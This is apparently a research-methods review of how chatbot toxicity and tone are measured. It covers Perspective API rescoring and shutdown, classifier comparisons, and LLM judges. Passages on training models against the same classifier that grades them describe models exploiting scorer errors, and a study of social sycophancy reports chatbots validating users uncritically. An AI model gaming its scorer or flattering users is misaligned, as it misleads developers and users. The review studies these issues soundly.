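More provocative prompts can raise models' scores from the bottom of the scale, but the scores may then reach the top. On toxic prompts, Zhang and colleagues report toxicity probabilities of 98.4%, 98.8% and 99.5% for three models without instruction training, which leaves almost no room for differences between them. A model that does badly on provocative prompts may also still be polite to ordinary users.

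### A different task or subject

A ranking of models may hold only for the task that the researchers chose. Besides comparing classifiers, Gugg and colleagues tested what happens when the task or the subject changes. They asked the same five models to summarise the prompts from four safety benchmarks instead of responding to them. In a separate test, they had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts to be about finance, sports, social media or chemical engineering. The table shows the percentage of responses to toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that Perspective scored at 0.5 or more:

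| Model | Original task | Summarising | Finance version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Mistral | 5.9 | 24.4 | 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.2 | 18.1 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek | 3.2 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2 | 0.5 | 17.6 | 0.0 |

Llama 2 is tied for most toxic on the original task but is by far the least toxic at summarising. The original ranking is not very secure, because there were only about 220 toxic prompts. Qwen2's 0.5% is a single response, and Llama 2's 5.9% is 13. The increases in the second column, however, are much too large to be due to chance.

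The models' responses did contain more offensive language when they summarised. But the instructions were to capture the "core intent" of the text without omitting or rephrasing anything, so a model that followed them had to repeat offensive material. Whether the classifier was right to flag these summaries depends on the construct. The flags are correct if a company wants summaries without abusive language. If the construct is hostility towards the user, many of them are probably false positives, and the classifier's specificity is lower for summaries than for ordinary responses.

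Two of the other benchmarks show how a score can lose its meaning when the task changes from answering requests to summarising them. HarmBench measures how often a model carries out harmful requests. Mistral's rate fell from 89% to 13%, as one would expect, because a summary of a request for bomb-making instructions contains no instructions. Do-Not-Answer measures how often a model refuses such requests, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 92% to 38%. Gugg and colleagues count this fall as an increase in harmful output. That makes sense for direct answers, but a summary such as "The user wants to know how to forge a prescription" neither refuses nor helps. Summarising seems to make models safer on HarmBench and more dangerous on Do-Not-Answer, though the models may be doing much the same thing on both.

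The effect of changing the subject is harder to explain. Perspective flagged fewer responses in all four subject areas, and Gugg and colleagues suggest that specialised vocabulary causes the classifier to miss toxicity. That may be part of the reason, but the models were also answering new prompts, so their responses may have been politer. An insult that GPT-4o has rewritten for a financial setting may be less provoking than the original. Claude 3 Haiku, another language model, rated the quality of the rewritten toxic prompts at 4.0 to 4.3 out of 5 on average, but it didn't rate the models' responses, and the study reports no human labels for them.

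To test whether the classifier's scores depend on topic, researchers could collect remarks about investments, football and chemistry that readers find equally contemptuous, and compare the scores. To test whether the models respond more contemptuously to some versions of the prompts than to others, they need readers to label a sample of responses to each version.

Some of the changes are also too small to interpret. For neutral statements from ToxiGen, Gugg and colleagues describe a significant increase in harmful responses for the finance version, with an odds ratio of 7.2. But they define a ratio above 1 as a decrease, and their table shows the rate falling to zero, with no model above 0.3%. When rates are this close to zero, a few responses can produce a large ratio.

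### Reading a comparison of five chatbots

People more often compare commercial chatbots than small open models, and they usually have no control over the prompts. For *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the researchers collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared through public links. They scored the messages with Detoxify and with OpenAI's moderation endpoint. The table gives the percentage of the chatbots' responses that each detector flagged, and the percentage of conversations with at least one flagged response:

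| Chatbot | Responses, Detoxify | Responses, OpenAI | Conversations, Detoxify | Conversations, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| Perplexity | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Grok | 3.7 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Gemini | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| Claude | 6.4 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

The chatbots' toxicity ranking depends on the column. Claude ranks as the most toxic in the first column, but Grok ranks first in the second, at twice Claude's rate, and Claude ranks fourth in the last.

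Claude's high figure comes from only 946 conversations, compared with 102,740 for ChatGPT. Detoxify flagged roughly 240 of Claude's responses, but these came from at most about 45 conversations. That is an average of more than five flagged responses in each of those conversations, compared with about two for ChatGPT. A few long conversations could therefore account for much of Claude's 6.4%. If we count flagged conversations instead of responses, Detoxify's figures for Claude and Grok are too close to tell apart, because the standard error for Claude is about 0.7 points.

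Detoxify's narrower scores hint at what it was flagging. Averaged over users' and chatbots' messages together, the obscenity score was 0.030 for Claude and 0.012 for Grok, but the insult scores were nearly the same, at 0.013 and 0.012. Claude's excess could come from swearing or from sexual fiction that users asked for, which may not be hostile.

The detectors also differ in a way that no single threshold could explain. Detoxify flagged more user messages than OpenAI's endpoint did for all five chatbots, but fewer responses for every chatbot except Claude. If Detoxify's threshold of 0.1 were simply too low, it would flag more of both. Yan and colleagues suggest that the two detectors are calibrated differently for users' and assistants' styles of writing. If so, they may also be calibrated differently for the styles of different chatbots, and that differential error would spoil this comparison.

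The scored messages also differed somewhat between models. The researchers used Detoxify only for languages it supports, which excluded 12% of the messages in Claude's conversations and 28% of those in ChatGPT's. Average response length ranged from about 570 tokens for Perplexity and Claude to 1,230 for ChatGPT. If the researchers gave Detoxify whole responses, it would have processed most of a typical Claude response but less than half of a typical ChatGPT response.

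Users sought information in 63% of requests to Perplexity, compared with 34% of requests to ChatGPT. In each chatbot's conversations, users with higher toxicity scores tended to get responses with higher scores, with rank correlations of 0.45 to 0.66. Yan and colleagues conclude that toxic users elicit more toxic responses, which is plausible, but some of the correlation could come from the detectors. When a user pastes in an abusive email to get help with it and the chatbot quotes it, the email's words raise both scores.

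Some results hold for both detectors and both ways of counting. Perplexity always has the lowest rate, and Grok's is always higher than ChatGPT's and Gemini's. These are reasonable conclusions about what the detectors flag in shared conversations, but they don't show that Grok would treat the same user with more hostility. Suppose Grok and ChatGPT were both hostile in 1% of responses and OpenAI's endpoint detected 80% of these. Specificities of 94.4% for Grok and 97.9% for ChatGPT would then produce the observed rates of 6.3% and 2.9%. We don't know the real specificities because the toxicity scores, unlike the labels for topics and completed requests, were not checked against human judgments.

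People also choose which conversations to share, and may be more likely to share shocking or funny responses. The Grok conversations date from December 2024 to October 2025, while ChatGPT's go back to May 2023 and include several generations of models. To compare today's chatbots, researchers would have to give them all the same prompts and have readers label some of each chatbot's responses without knowing which chatbot wrote them.

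## What happens when the measuring tool changes, closes or also trains the model?

When a scoring tool changes, the same text can get a different score. When it closes, nobody can check its old scores or add new models to an old comparison. If developers use one tool both to train a model and to grade it, they can't detect the tool's mistakes from the grade.

### The same prompts, scored again

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without giving researchers version numbers, and said it couldn't announce every update. To measure the effect, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts in February 2023 and compared the results with the scores published in 2020. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues call this a 49% fall in both the preprint and the published paper, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat the figure,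 but the correct figure from these counts is 46%.

Rescoring changed about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 from non-toxic to toxic. The dataset originally had 25,000 full sentences in each quarter of Perspective's scale, but after rescoring the top quarter had about 5,200 and the bottom quarter 48,600. Scores for threats moved about twice as far as scores for toxicity, so studies of threats are probably affected more.

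Many of the largest changes look like corrections. The score for the harmless opening "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, while the score for a prompt containing a common obscenity rose from 0.11 to 0.89. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a new multilingual model that reads text as characters instead of words, which may account for some of the changes. The newer scores are probably more accurate, but a 2023 paper may report less toxicity than a 2020 paper only because Perspective had improved.

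### Old labels with new scores

Many researchers scored their own models' responses but kept the published toxic and non-toxic labels for the prompts. Pozzobon and colleagues consider this incorrect because the two sets of scores come from conflicting versions of the tool. When they rescored only the responses of five older models, measured toxicity fell for both groups of prompts. When they also rescored the prompts, it rose again, especially for the toxic group.

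It may seem odd that relabelling the prompts can make both groups look worse. Here is an example with roughly the real numbers of prompts but invented response rates:

| Prompts | Number | Responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic in 2020 and in 2023 | 12,000 | 60% |
| Toxic in 2020 only | 10,000 | 20% |
| Non-toxic in both years | 77,000 | 10% |

With the 2020 labels, the model's responses are flagged for 42% of toxic prompts and 10% of non-toxic ones. With the 2023 labels, the rates are 60% and 11%, although the responses and their scores are the same. Both rates rise because the prompts relabelled as non-toxic led to flagged responses less often than the remaining toxic prompts, but more often than the other non-toxic ones. Two papers using different labels could therefore report 42% and 60% for the same model.

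### Rankings and borrowed results

The HELM benchmark added models at different times and kept their original scores. In April 2023, when HELM was less than six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored responses of all 37 models. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd, where first is least toxic, because its toxic fraction fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 31st to 34th although its toxic fraction stayed at 10.1%.

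The number of rank changes makes the damage look somewhat worse than it was. An Anthropic model fell five places when its toxic fraction rose from 9.3% to 9.5%. HELM used 1,000 prompts with five responses each, so a figure near 10% has a sampling error of at least 0.4 percentage points, and ranks that depend on such small differences were never very informative. Cohere's models stayed among the ten least toxic throughout. But text-curie-001's rise of 12 places came entirely from changes in the tool.

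Researchers who develop ways to make models less toxic often copy the results of older methods from earlier papers. Because Perspective's scores tended to fall over time, this favours the newest method. For example, the paper on UDDIA, a method from late 2022, reported an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% and compared it with other methods' scores from 2021. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the responses from all the methods, UDDIA's figure fell to 23.6%, but it looked worse relative to the other methods than it had before. Its relative position on toxic fraction hardly changed.

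Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing a model's responses along with the date of scoring, and rescoring responses published by others instead of copying their scores. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they suggest rescoring a fixed control set of texts whenever a model is added. If those scores change, the tool has changed, and the older models' responses need rescoring.

### Editions of a dictionary

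Researchers who keep a copy of a dictionary's original word list and program can rerun a ten-year-old analysis and get the same numbers. The same is true of classifiers with downloadable weights, such as Detoxify. But as Hartmann and colleagues point out, the model behind OpenAI's moderation endpoint may change while the endpoint's name, which ends in "latest", stays the same, so rerunning an analysis may give different numbers.

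Scores from different editions of a dictionary may still not be comparable. LIWC's developers have changed its categories as well as adding words. Older editions counted a broad set of pleasant words as positive emotion. LIWC-22 has a narrow category for words about emotions and a separate, broader one for positive tone. A drop in "positive emotion" between an old study and a new one may therefore come from the narrower definition. Editions can also differ in accuracy. The second Moral Foundations Dictionary predicted Facebook users' values better than the first.

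Researchers can easily check for this by scoring the old texts with the new edition, if someone kept the texts. But a dictionary that is never updated becomes outdated as people invent new slurs and change how they use old words. Hartmann and colleagues accept that Perspective needed retraining for this reason, but they object that Jigsaw neither let researchers choose a version nor published a log of the changes. They recommend the system used in EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, a popular program for testing language models. Each task has a version number, which contributors raise when a change makes new scores no longer comparable with old ones.

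### After Perspective closes

Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason and says it will not directly help users move to another tool.

The closure doesn't invalidate old comparisons between models that were scored at the same time, but nobody will be able to check those scores or find out how a model from 2027 would have done on the same scale. Others can rescore the responses with a different tool and extend the comparison only if the researchers published the responses and not just averages.

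Hartmann and colleagues found 241 affected papers. Besides those on language models, 83 used Perspective as a baseline when testing toxicity detectors and 50 used it to study online discussions. The true total is probably higher, because they couldn't obtain the full text of 57 papers, and they found 12 papers that their search had missed by tracing the sources of datasets.

To preserve what they could, they ran 77 public datasets through Perspective between May and August 2026 and released scores for 5.9 million texts. The archive includes RealToxicityPrompts, ToxicChat and the Civil Comments data. It contains scores and identifiers but not the texts. Users must get those from the original datasets, some of which may disappear.

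Researchers will be able to use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts. They could also fit a formula that converts the new classifier's scores into approximate Perspective scores. The formula might not work for chatbot outputs, though, because most of the archived texts are human comments and the two classifiers may make different errors on machine-written text.

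The archive also can't show what scores Perspective would have given a paper's texts in 2021, because it records Perspective as it was in 2026. Perspective had no public version numbers, so each score comes with the time of the query. If Jigsaw updated the model during those three months, the archive mixes two versions. For RealToxicityPrompts, at least, researchers can compare scores from three periods, because Cohere Labs' *black-box-api-challenges* includes public scores from 2023.

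Hartmann and colleagues want the archive to serve only as a historical reference. For new studies, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with open weights.

### What should replace it?

They also set out ten requirements for a successor, five technical and five about governance:

| Technical | Governance |
|---|---|
| Fixed versions that researchers can cite | Independence from any company and from the models it grades |
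| A stated construct, with its limits | Open weights, training data and labelling instructions |
| Information about the speaker, the target and the conversation | A definition developed with the communities affected |
| Scores that reflect how far people agree | Continuous outside audits, with published corrections |
| Separate tests for every language | Several funders, so that no single one can end it |

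Some of these conflict with each other. A tool that uses information about the speaker could distinguish a reclaimed slur from an attack, but it would need personal data about the people involved. Publishing details about the annotators raises a similar privacy problem.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, no existing classifier has both fixed versions and a clearly stated construct. Detoxify uses Jigsaw's construct and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma let researchers write their own definition in the prompt. This is an improvement for constructs such as hostility towards the user, but others can repeat the measurement only if the researchers publish the exact prompt and the model version.

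ROOST, which develops open safety tools, may provide some of what is missing. It launched with $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*. Its model collection now includes Shieldstral, a small open classifier for text and images from the French company Mistral, according to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo*. Having several funders makes sudden closure less likely, but some of them also build the language models researchers would want to grade. These classifiers were made for moderation, so they need testing against readers' judgments before being used to measure tone.

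Many users of Perspective may replace it with general language models rather than another classifier. That is the advice on a support forum run by Discourse, which makes software for online communities.

Hartmann and colleagues haven't tested any successor against their requirements or estimated what one would cost. They acknowledge that those requirements mostly reflect researchers' priorities, and they warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than its closed competitors. Jigsaw published data, documentation and bias tests for Perspective, so outsiders had much more to criticise.

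### When one tool does everything

A developer can use a toxicity classifier at four stages. The classifier can filter high-scoring documents out of the training data, label examples that teach another model what toxic text looks like, reward the language model for low-scoring responses during training, and grade the finished model.

Researchers have used Perspective both to train models and to measure the toxicity of their outputs. Google and DeepMind filtered training data with it, and its scores supplied the labels for DExperts, a method of steering a model away from toxic text. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) set a model's reward to 1 minus the Perspective score of its output, then used Perspective to evaluate the results. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) rewarded a model after each sentence, according to how much that sentence had lowered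 the text's Perspective score.

The problem is that every stage has the same errors. If the classifier wrongly flags text about gay people, the filter removes such text, the reward discourages the model from writing it, and the final grade improves because there is less of it. If the classifier misses polite contempt, the filter lets it through, training doesn't discourage it and the grade doesn't count it. Here is an example with invented numbers:

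| Type of response | Chance of a flag | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open insults | 90% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Polite contempt | 10% | 3% | 4% |
| Harmless mentions of gay people | 25% | 4% | 0.5% |
| **All flagged responses** | | **4.0%** | **0.7%** |
| **All hostile responses** | | **6.0%** | **4.2%** |

The flag rate falls by 82%, but hostility falls by only 30%. About 27% of the apparent improvement comes from the model mentioning gay people less often, which the developer could not tell from the scores.

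In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-2 with Perspective as the reward. They compared this method, also called Quark, with others, including DAPT, which trains a model further on selected text. Perspective rated at least one of 25 responses toxic for 36% of prompts with DAPT and 3.5% with Quark. But when people compared pairs of responses to prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, they chose Quark's response as less toxic 12% of the time and DAPT's equally often. The paper's overall claim that readers found Quark less toxic than every other method is wrong for DAPT.

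Quark may merely have learned to score well on Perspective, but there are other explanations. If every response carried the same independent risk, those figures would correspond to about 1.8% and 0.14% of single responses, and a comparison of random pairs could easily miss that gap. Readers did favour Quark on story-writing prompts, by 16% to 10%. Some of the gap may also come from an outdated score, because the DAPT score was copied from the 2021 paper and DAPT's relative position improved the most when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything.

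Measuring a model with the same classifier that trained it can also give the right answer. In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues used one sentiment classifier both to train GPT-2 to write more positively and to measure the result. Readers found the trained model's text more positive in 58% of pairs and the original model's in 4%. Without the readers, there would have been no way to tell whether the model had learned to write more positively or to exploit the classifier's errors.

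### Is a second tool independent?

One remedy is to train with one tool and grade with another. Welbl and colleagues trained a separate classifier to filter outputs, so that Perspective wouldn't both filter and grade the responses. But they chose Perspective to filter the training data because it most closely matched the target of the automatic evaluation. That choice helps lower the score, but it also makes the score weaker evidence that the model is less toxic.

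Researchers can also score the same outputs with a second classifier. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) repeated its evaluation with an open classifier because Perspective's scores can change over time, and the relative results were the same. This protects well against unannounced updates, but the two classifiers may still make the same errors, depending on how the second was trained to identify toxicity.

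Welbl and colleagues' separate classifier and some versions of Detoxify were trained on the Civil Comments data, whose labelling Jigsaw sponsored, according to Sketch Engine's *Toxicity Corpus*. Suppose two classifiers each miss 30% of hostile responses. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 9% of those responses. If training on the same labels gave them the same errors, both could miss the full 30%, and their agreement would make the result look better supported than it is. A more independent check would use labels made by different people under different instructions, preferably for chatbot responses.

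A dictionary used as the second tool may not be independent either. Welbl and colleagues trained their models on C4, a large collection of web pages already filtered with a list of insults, vulgar terms and slurs. A model trained on C4 would probably score well on a similar word list because it had rarely seen those words in training, even if it had learned many other ways to express contempt.

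## Are language models better judges than dictionaries and classifiers?

Language models are often better judges. A model given a written definition and the whole conversation can avoid many of the mistakes that word lists and toxicity classifiers make. But agreement with human readers ranges from very high to barely better than chance, depending on the construct, the prompt and the model, so language models need to be checked against human labels as much as the older tools do.

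### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge is a general language model that researchers prompt to rate or label another model's response. The prompt usually contains a definition of the construct, the user's message, the response and the permitted answers, such as "yes" and "no" or 1 to 5. Some researchers also add labelled examples.

Suppose a researcher gives a judge the refusal about Dana together with the user's request. The prompt defines hostility as "insults or contempt that the chatbot directs at the user", and says that words repeated from the request don't count. A capable model will probably answer "no", because it can see in the request that "worthless idiot" was the user's phrase. If the definition included quoted insults, the same judge should answer "yes". Perspective can't switch definitions like this, because its own is built into its training data. But a judge that receives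 only the question "Is this toxic?" doesn't have this advantage.

A judge can also produce a score. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MoVa*, asked language models to output 1 if a text involved a moral foundation and 0 if it didn't, and then compared the probabilities of the two outputs:

score = P(1) / (P(0) + P(1))

If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.6 and "0" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. As with a classifier, this doesn't mean that readers would agree 75% of the time.

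Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open-weight language models fine-tuned to check text against a policy in the prompt. Llama Guard receives a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, and outputs either "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories. ShieldGemma answers whether a text violates a policy, and the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" is the score. Because they were trained on safety policies, replacing the policy with a definition of hostile tone may change the output less than it should.

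### Comparisons on the same sentences

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared judges directly with older tools. The language model Grok 4.1 wrote sentences with varying levels of sentiment or toxicity. Ten people rated the sentiment of each of 501 sentences, and 15 people rated the toxicity of each of 521 others, from 1 to 7. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the same sentences using three prompts and four rating scales, which gave 120 versions of the judge for each construct. The table shows how far each tool's average was from the readers' average, after conversion to the 1–7 scale:

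| Construct | Tool | Difference from readers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | LLM judges (average) | 0.07 |
| Sentiment | VADER | 0.05 |
| Sentiment | TextBlob, another dictionary tool | 0.02 |
| Toxicity | LLM judges (average) | 0.16 |
| Toxicity | Perspective | 0.82 |
| Toxicity | Detoxify | 1.03 |

The dictionary tools estimated average sentiment slightly more accurately than the judges did, but only because their errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On individual sentences, the judges' errors averaged 0.37 points, and the dictionary tools' errors were larger.

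The judges' advantage on toxicity looks much bigger, but some of it may come from converting the classifiers' scores to the readers' 1–7 scale. Perspective and Detoxify estimate how likely people are to call a text toxic, whereas the readers rated how toxic it was. Suppose nearly every reader gives a mildly rude sentence 3 out of 7, and 10% of people would call it toxic. A score of 0.1 would then be correct, but it converts to 1.6, an apparent error of 1.4 points. Comparing how well each tool ranks the sentences would avoid this problem. The sentences also varied in toxicity by design, which makes high agreement easier to reach than on a chatbot's mostly polite responses.

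Language model judges may also be harder to mislead with vocabulary. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, used a language model to rate how skilfully chatbots conducted cognitive behavioural therapy. When they added therapy terms to the chatbots' responses, the average skill score did not rise (0.232 before and 0.228 after). A dictionary of therapy terms would have given the altered responses higher scores.

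Some of the highest agreement between language models and people on emotion comes from rating single words without context. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, found that GPT-4o's ratings of words for happiness, sadness, anger, fear and disgust correlated with people's ratings at 0.89 to 0.93, though its arousal ratings correlated at only 0.79. A language model could therefore help to write an emotion dictionary, but these results are weak evidence of how well it judges the tone of a paragraph. The human ratings were also public, so they may have been in GPT-4o's training data. The model's ratings varied less between runs than people's ratings varied between individuals, so 20 runs can't replace a panel of 20 readers.

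### Moral content

People disagree a lot about which moral foundations a text expresses, which makes it hard to say whether a judge is right. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, dealt with this by estimating each annotator's error rates and the correct labels together. Suppose 20% of texts express loyalty, and three annotators each detect half of those texts and wrongly label 5% of the others. If one annotator says "loyalty" and two don't, a majority vote gives "no". But the two possibilities have these weights:

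loyalty: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025

no loyalty: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.036

The probability of loyalty is therefore 0.025 / 0.061, or about 41%.

They applied this method to labels from nearly 700 people and from Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, covering more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news passages. On average, the models missed 19.4% of the moral content and people missed 52.7%. The models also had more false alarms, 16.1% compared with 10.1%. They typically ranked among the best quarter of annotators on balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

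The method may favour the models, because it treated each one as an additional annotator when estimating the correct labels. The news passages had only about 1.3 human labels each, so a model's own label was a large part of the evidence about whether it was right.

A rater with better balanced accuracy can also give a worse estimate of how common something is. When labelling tweets for care, Claude missed 7.2% of the tweets that expressed it and wrongly labelled 35.8% of the others, while the average person missed 50.3% and wrongly labelled 6.9%. If 10% of a chatbot's responses expressed care and these error rates applied, Claude would report 41% and the average person 11%. The person's estimate would be close only because the missed cases and false labels nearly cancelled out, but a study that reported Claude's rate without correction would give a figure about four times too high.

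Some of the disagreement between language models and human annotators comes from different ideas of what counts as moral content. In one example, a Reddit commenter urges someone whose cat is missing to call the police. No human annotator found any moral language in the comment, but Claude labelled it with authority, among other moral foundations, because it appeals to the police. Skorski and Landowska count this as moral content that people missed. A researcher who wants to know whether a text endorses respect for authority could reasonably call the authority label a false positive.

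Chen and colleagues compared prompted language models with a dictionary and with classifiers trained for the task. One set of classifiers, Mformer, was trained on tweets, news and Reddit comments, and it did better than GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on text from those three sources. GPT-4o mini did significantly better on three of four other kinds of text, the exception being a set of longer arguments. These later results matter for chatbots because their responses also differ from the text classifiers are usually trained on. Adding moral word lists to GPT-4o mini's prompt did not significantly improve its performance.

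Most of these texts were written by people, but one collection consisted of language models' answers, labelled with values such as security and tradition. The prompted models did better than two specially trained models on the part of this collection that was unlike those two models' training data, labelling 87% of cases correctly.

### Toxicity in customer service

A judge can fail because it misunderstands the rating scale, even if it recognises rudeness. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots for online shops. Three people had rated each response for toxicity from 1 to 5, where 5 meant polite and respectful. Four small open models rated 1,941 responses, first with a short rubric and then with the longer guideline the annotators had used.

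Krippendorff's alpha between Qwen 3.5 9B and the human ratings was −0.40 with the short rubric, which is worse than chance, and 0.76 with the full guideline. For Llama 3.1 8B, alpha rose from −0.54 to 0.64. With the short rubric, Llama partly reversed the scale, and flipping its scores would have raised alpha to 0.39. This mistake is easy to make because the model has to rate the response's "toxicity" on a scale where the highest number means least toxic. The Qwen models instead gave too many responses a 1 or 2.

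Janusko and colleagues also adapted the judges to human ratings without changing the models themselves. They placed 32 vectors before the text, which the model processes like extra words, and used 9,615 labelled responses to adjust the vectors until the model tended to output the average human rating. The adapted Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with people better than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did. That comparison favours Qwen, since the two GPT models received only the short rubric and no training examples. But the adaptation also helped on ToxiGen, which contains a different kind of text, where Qwen reached an alpha of 0.62.

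The adapted judges were usually within one point of the human rating more than 94% of the time. But most responses had a human rating of 4 or 5, so a judge that always answered 4 would also usually be within one point.

### Validation and softened criticism

Judges seem to have more trouble with subtler qualities of tone. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four chatbots 1,000 Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and other users had found them at fault. An older model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response validated the person's feelings or behaviour, softened its criticism ("indirectness"), or accepted the person's account of the situation ("framing"). Two people labelled 100 of the responses using the same rubrics:

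| | Kappa between the two people | Kappa between GPT-4o and each person | Rate according to each person | Rate according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 0.56 | 0.26 and 0.27 | 63% and 58% | 72% |
| Indirectness | 0.36 | 0.34 and 0.22 | 26% and 30% | 40% |
| Framing | 0.62 | 0.30 and 0.19 | 31% and 36% | 53% |

The two people agreed only weakly on indirectness, so no judge could have matched both of them well. On validation and framing, they agreed much more with each other than with GPT-4o. GPT-4o also found more of all three qualities than either person did.

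The study's main finding was that three of the four chatbots were more sycophantic in the interface that ordinary users see than in the one for developers. For framing, GPT-4o flagged 63% of ChatGPT's responses in the developer interface and 93% in the consumer interface, but its error rates make these figures hard to interpret. The two people agreed about framing on 83 responses. The published rates imply that GPT-4o flagged 19 of the 25 they labelled positive and 24 of the 58 they labelled negative, for a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 59%. Even if every response accepted the user's account, a judge with these error rates would flag only about 76% of them on average, which is less than the 93% GPT-4o flagged in the consumer interface.

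Since GPT-4o flagged 93%, it must have been more sensitive on ChatGPT's responses than it appeared in the check. Its errors may differ between chatbots or interfaces, which would undermine the comparison. The estimate could also be off because the sample was deliberately chosen to cover the range of the judge's scores and included only 100 responses across four chatbots, too few to settle which explanation is right.

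Klem and Peters avoided the problem when they measured a fourth quality, which they call moral sycophancy. They described each conflict twice, once from each side, and required the chatbot to say only whether the writer was at fault. They counted a chatbot as sycophantic if it cleared both sides, so they didn't need a judge. On this measure, DeepSeek was much less sycophantic in the consumer interface (43%) than in the developer interface (82%).

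Judges can do better when the question is narrower. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge checked each response for one specific violation of a rubric. On 90 responses, agreement between the judge and people had a kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.76 for agreement among people. The two studies measured different things, so the narrower question may not fully explain the better result.

A judge that agrees with an expert about as well as two experts agree with each other still may not be able to replace a person. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied how models respond when users disagree with them. For labels of what happened to the model's original claim, kappa was 0.52 between the judge and an expert and 0.54 between two experts. But when both experts chose the same one of four possible labels, the judge agreed with them only 45% of the time. It agreed 85% of the time after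 the labels were reduced to whether the model kept or dropped its claim, so a researcher could trust it with that distinction but not with the four labels.

### Prompts, scales and versions

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that changing only the rating scale shifted judges' average toxicity ratings by up to 0.93 points out of 7. Judges did worst on a scale from −3 to 3, where they rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, perhaps because they treated zero as "neutral" rather than "moderately toxic". More detailed prompts reduced this problem.

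No model was consistently the best judge. In judging toxicity, GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, ranked first with four combinations of prompt and scale and ninth with two others. Researchers can therefore get different answers by trying several judges, just as they can by trying several dictionaries. It is harder for them to pick a convenient result if they choose the prompt, scale and model on one set of labelled responses and test them on another.

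Even the number of questions in a prompt can matter. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini about all five moral foundations at once instead of in separate prompts, F1 on Reddit comments rose from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. The wording also differed, with one prompt asking whether the text "expresses" a foundation and the other whether it "involves" one. But F1 rose by a similar amount when separate prompts included the model's labels for the other four foundations. The model seems to use the fact that some foundations often occur together. This helps on similar text, but could cause errors on chatbot responses in which the foundations occur in different combinations.

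Commercial models can also change during a study. On 5 May 2026, while Klem and Peters were collecting responses, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5.3 Instant, with GPT-5.5 Instant. Klem and Peters had to adapt their program to keep selecting GPT-5.3. For their judge, they requested a dated version of GPT-4o, which prevents silent updates for as long as OpenAI offers that version.

### Agreement between judges

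Language model judges can agree because they share errors, as toxicity classifiers can. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) compared experts' ratings of human-written replies to hate speech with those of 12 open models, mostly from 2024. The replies were rated for aggressiveness and three other qualities.

One of the best judges, OLMo 2 32B, also compared pairs of replies to the same hateful message. Its average kappa was 0.39 with the other models but only 0.11 with the experts. For coherence, its kappa reached 0.76 with Llama 3.3 70B but only 0.21 with the experts. Noisy expert labels could explain some of the gap, but a researcher who saw only the 0.76 would trust both models far too much.

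The ratings of aggressiveness also show why a correlation isn't enough to establish agreement. The model with the highest rank correlation with the experts, 0.43, had a kappa of only 0.07. It ranked the replies somewhat as the experts did but used the scale very differently. Four of the 12 models gave every reply a score of 1 in almost all of the tests.

Averaging several judges helps to the extent that their errors differ. If three judges have equally large errors with a correlation of r, averaging multiplies the typical error by √((1 + 2r)/3). This reduces the error by 42% if the errors are independent, but by only 7% if the correlation is 0.8. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, combining three different models reduced the average deviation from readers by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment. This worked well because some models tended to rate too high and others too low, but it wouldn't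 correct a mistake that all three had learned.

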